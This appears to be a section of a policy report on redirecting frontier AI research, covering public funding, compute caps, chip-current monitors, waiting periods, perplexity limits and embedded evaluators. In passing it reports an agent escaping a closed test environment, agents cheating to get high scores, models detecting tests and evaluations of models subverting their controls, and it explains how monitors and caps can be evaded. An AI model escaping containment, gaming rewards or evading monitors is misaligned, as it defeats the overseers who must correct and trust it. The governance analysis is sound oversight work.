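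## How governments and companies could redirect research

Governments have begun paying for safety research without knowing how much their spending reduces risk. They could also buy only dependable systems, cap the compute that goes into capability research, make developers wait before using a new model, or send in outside evaluators. Paying for research is the easiest of these measures to introduce because it doesn't force anyone to do anything.

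### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 its partners had helped raise the fund to £27 million. The project gives outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme in which experts describe a system such as an electricity grid mathematically and define what counts as safe. An AI then proposes an action with a proof that it meets those conditions, and a separate program checks the proof. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the mathematical description matches the real grid.

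Together the two programmes come to about $115 million over several years. Anthropic seems to have spent more than that on safety compute alone in one quarter. Even with the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, public money can't change the overall balance between safety and capability much. It is more useful for work that companies neglect, such as research on rare catastrophes or on designs that nobody expects to sell. It is wasted on research a company would have done anyway, or on capability research labelled as safety.

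Some people want a public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, though the idea remains a proposal. Gary Marcus proposed one in 2017. CERN's budget is less than $2 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in an average month in spring 2026. A laboratory of that size could study existing models and publish everything it found, but it couldn't keep up with the leading companies. One large enough to keep up would be another competitor, and might make the race worse unless its rivals believed that it would go slowly.

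### Purchasing, prizes and liability

A government can also promise to pay for a result and leave companies to work out how to achieve it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion toward buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Makers had to meet a published specification and offer the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they got about twice that price for roughly the first fifth of the doses. Two large companies joined quickly, and more than 150 million children had been vaccinated by 2020. But both companies' vaccines were already close to completion, so the money mostly paid for factories and supply, and the program is weaker evidence that such a promise can start research from nothing.

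A government might promise to place a large order for AI agents that do the same administrative task correctly on every repeated run. Developers would then have a reason to work on consistency, which has improved little by itself, and the government would pay nothing if none of them succeeded. A prize for a method that makes agents consistent would work similarly, except that the winner would have to publish the method.

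Both depend on a test that companies can't cheat. Such a test is harder to design for AI models than for vaccines, because some models can detect when they are being tested, and training on situations like those in the test can produce excellent scores but bad behaviour elsewhere. A careful buyer would keep the test secret and spread the payments over several years of actual use.

Holding companies liable for harm requires no new budget. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from paying for harm it carelessly causes. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough on its own. For disasters too large for a company to pay for, governments would have to act beforehand.

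### A cap on capability research

The most detailed plan for doing so is the one that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project. It has four steps, followed by the cap itself:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. If an agent started the job, the log records that too.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capability research from everything else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
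3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Once people can trust the figures, a company can promise to keep capability research below a certain share, or a government can require it. Dean and Larsen give this example of how a company might divide its compute before and after:

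| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company's research slows, but it can sell far more use of its existing models, so the cap costs it less than leaving the chips idle would.

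A company could evade the cap by doing research on somebody else's chips, or by calling capability research something else. It might also hide research in customer traffic, since some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no transcripts for an auditor to read. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. With the square-root returns in Gan's model, its research would go about 18% faster than at 15%, so the cap would still slow it a great deal.

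In their post introducing the plan, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI research done by AI makes progress much faster. Gan's assumptions imply that a cut from 66% to 15% would delay an 18-month project by about 20 months if the company gets no new chips, and by about nine if its compute doubles every six months, so a year seems plausible. Dean and Larsen don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

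The AI Futures Project had listed some simpler and some more ambitious rules in August. The simplest is a temporary halt, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Another would combine the minimum share for published safety research, eventually rising to 25%, with a minimum of 70% for serving customers. The group's ideal is a limit on risk itself, such as a less than 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year, and nobody can yet measure such a risk well enough for a court to uphold the limit.

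### Checking the chips

Auditors who rely on a company's own logs can miss computing that was not logged. Kimpson (2026) tested an external check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A coil around an AI chip's power supply measured the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering queries. Software learned to recognize the permitted work, which was idling and answering queries, and raised an alarm at anything else.

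The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the measurement windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is excellent for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The monitor can also fail silently if the operator secretly trains a model while it is learning what is normal, because it may then treat training as normal from then on.

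Cryptography offers a different check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a particular model and later prove that it produced a given answer. This could help an inspector confirm which model a company's research agents were using, but it wouldn't rule out the company running something else on other chips.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. A treaty that stopped training today would probably have to shut down data centres and use inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work, which would make a treaty much easier to accept.

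### A waiting period for new models

Amodei would limit what companies do with a new model after training it. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He doesn't object to using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which companies have long done. In the text Lifland quotes, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

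During the wait, research goes on with the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would multiply it by 2.2. A company that waits 60 days loses

$$60 \times \left(1 - \frac{2}{2.2}\right) \approx 5.5$$

days of progress, and it still has 60 days to study the new model before relying on it. The loss is larger if each model is a bigger advance, and it accumulates because slower research also delays the models that follow. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in all, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. Lifland's estimates are similar, but all of them come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

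A company could get around the words "significantly greater" by releasing many small improvements to its research agents and saying that none was significant. Lifland's figures generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement. A company might also use a rival's newer model for its research. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a waiting period also needs verified compute accounts, since an inspector must know that no hidden chips are running the restricted model.

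Besides trying its 14-day wait, Anthropic has moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't panic over the delay.

Another weakness of postponing a training run is that researchers can keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. Lifland warns that these build up into a "software overhang", which can lead to a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. Thieves could also take the unused ideas to China. A cap on research compute avoids much of this problem because it also slows the search for better algorithms.

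### Limits on how capable a model may be

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The company has at least shown that it can pause its work. By its own account, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent got out of a closed test environment.

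A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its loss and perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gave the right piece a probability of one quarter every time would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it chose at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better, and developers measure it after pre-training, before they train the model for particular tasks. It has tracked progress well for years, while one benchmark after another has become too easy. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

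He acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare, and that nobody can work out from a model's perplexity which dangerous things it can do. He also notes that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because no model can predict human writing perfectly, and that the measure leaves out everything that happens after pre-training.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two models had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries things and developers reward the results they want.

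Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be bad for safety, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat to get high scores, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Companies could also use the time to look for more efficient ways to train.

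Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a developer might game the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model has a perplexity of 4 on ordinary text without Zs, that 1% of the pieces in the test contain a Z, and that the model gives each of those a probability of one in a billion. Its overall perplexity would rise to about 4.9, so it would look clearly weaker than it was and might be allowed under the limit. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but subtler gaps in the training data would be harder to spot.

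In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, even if nobody cheated. It might achieve less, since companies would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover. Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would be good but not as good as the alternatives, and would accept it as one part of a wider set of rules.

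OpenAI and Anthropic have now published figures they used to keep secret. The companies could use perplexity as one of several warning signs without agreeing that it should be the limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need to be able to check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to get employee-like access. Six of them have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information but can't veto a report.

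METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

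Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a company's best research methods would speed up its rivals. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement where other experts might have disagreed. A government agency with its own cleared staff could check the evidence without publishing it, though no US law currently gives any agency that job.

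OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether training rewards models for subverting their own controls, whether models do this in tests or in use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

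Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilots are happening but says they don't meet that commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who agreed. Apollo has since said that OpenAI's limits on access may prevent it from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo can disclose this only because it insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. An evaluator without that right might have had to publish a vague report that readers could mistake for a finding of no problems.

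Funding is another difficulty. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. If only the company under investigation can afford the investigation, it has some influence over how thorough the next one will be. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments and industry to ensure that qualified evaluators have funding. A levy on all frontier developers would be one way to provide it.

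### What is law and what is voluntary

Very little of this is compulsory. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents since January 2026. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 24 minutes in the second quarter. Dean and Larsen would first put compute disclosures in these frameworks, then move them somewhere with heavier penalties, such as financial reports.

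The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and by allowing the European Commission to have a model withdrawn from the European market. That power is less useful against a model that a company uses only for its own research, the kind Amodei's waiting period targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its European duties. It keeps those duties separate from the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI may change as it likes.

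| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Law in California |
| Risk assessment for the largest models | Law in the EU |
| Liability for careless harm | Existing law |
| Independent audits under the White House accord | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary at Anthropic, voluntary pilots at OpenAI |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Voluntary trial at Anthropic |
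| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| Audited compute disclosure and a cap | Proposal |
| Perplexity limits | Proposal, though two companies have published figures |
| US government power to block dangerous models | Proposal |

In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent verifiers by 2028. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, that could be too late to affect the most important decisions.

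Both leading companies say they want binding rules. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and to set broader limits on pace. OpenAI says it is working with Congress on mandatory requirements, and that developers should slow down if they can't otherwise meet certain safety standards. Companies may need a law even to coordinate voluntarily, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can break competition law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.
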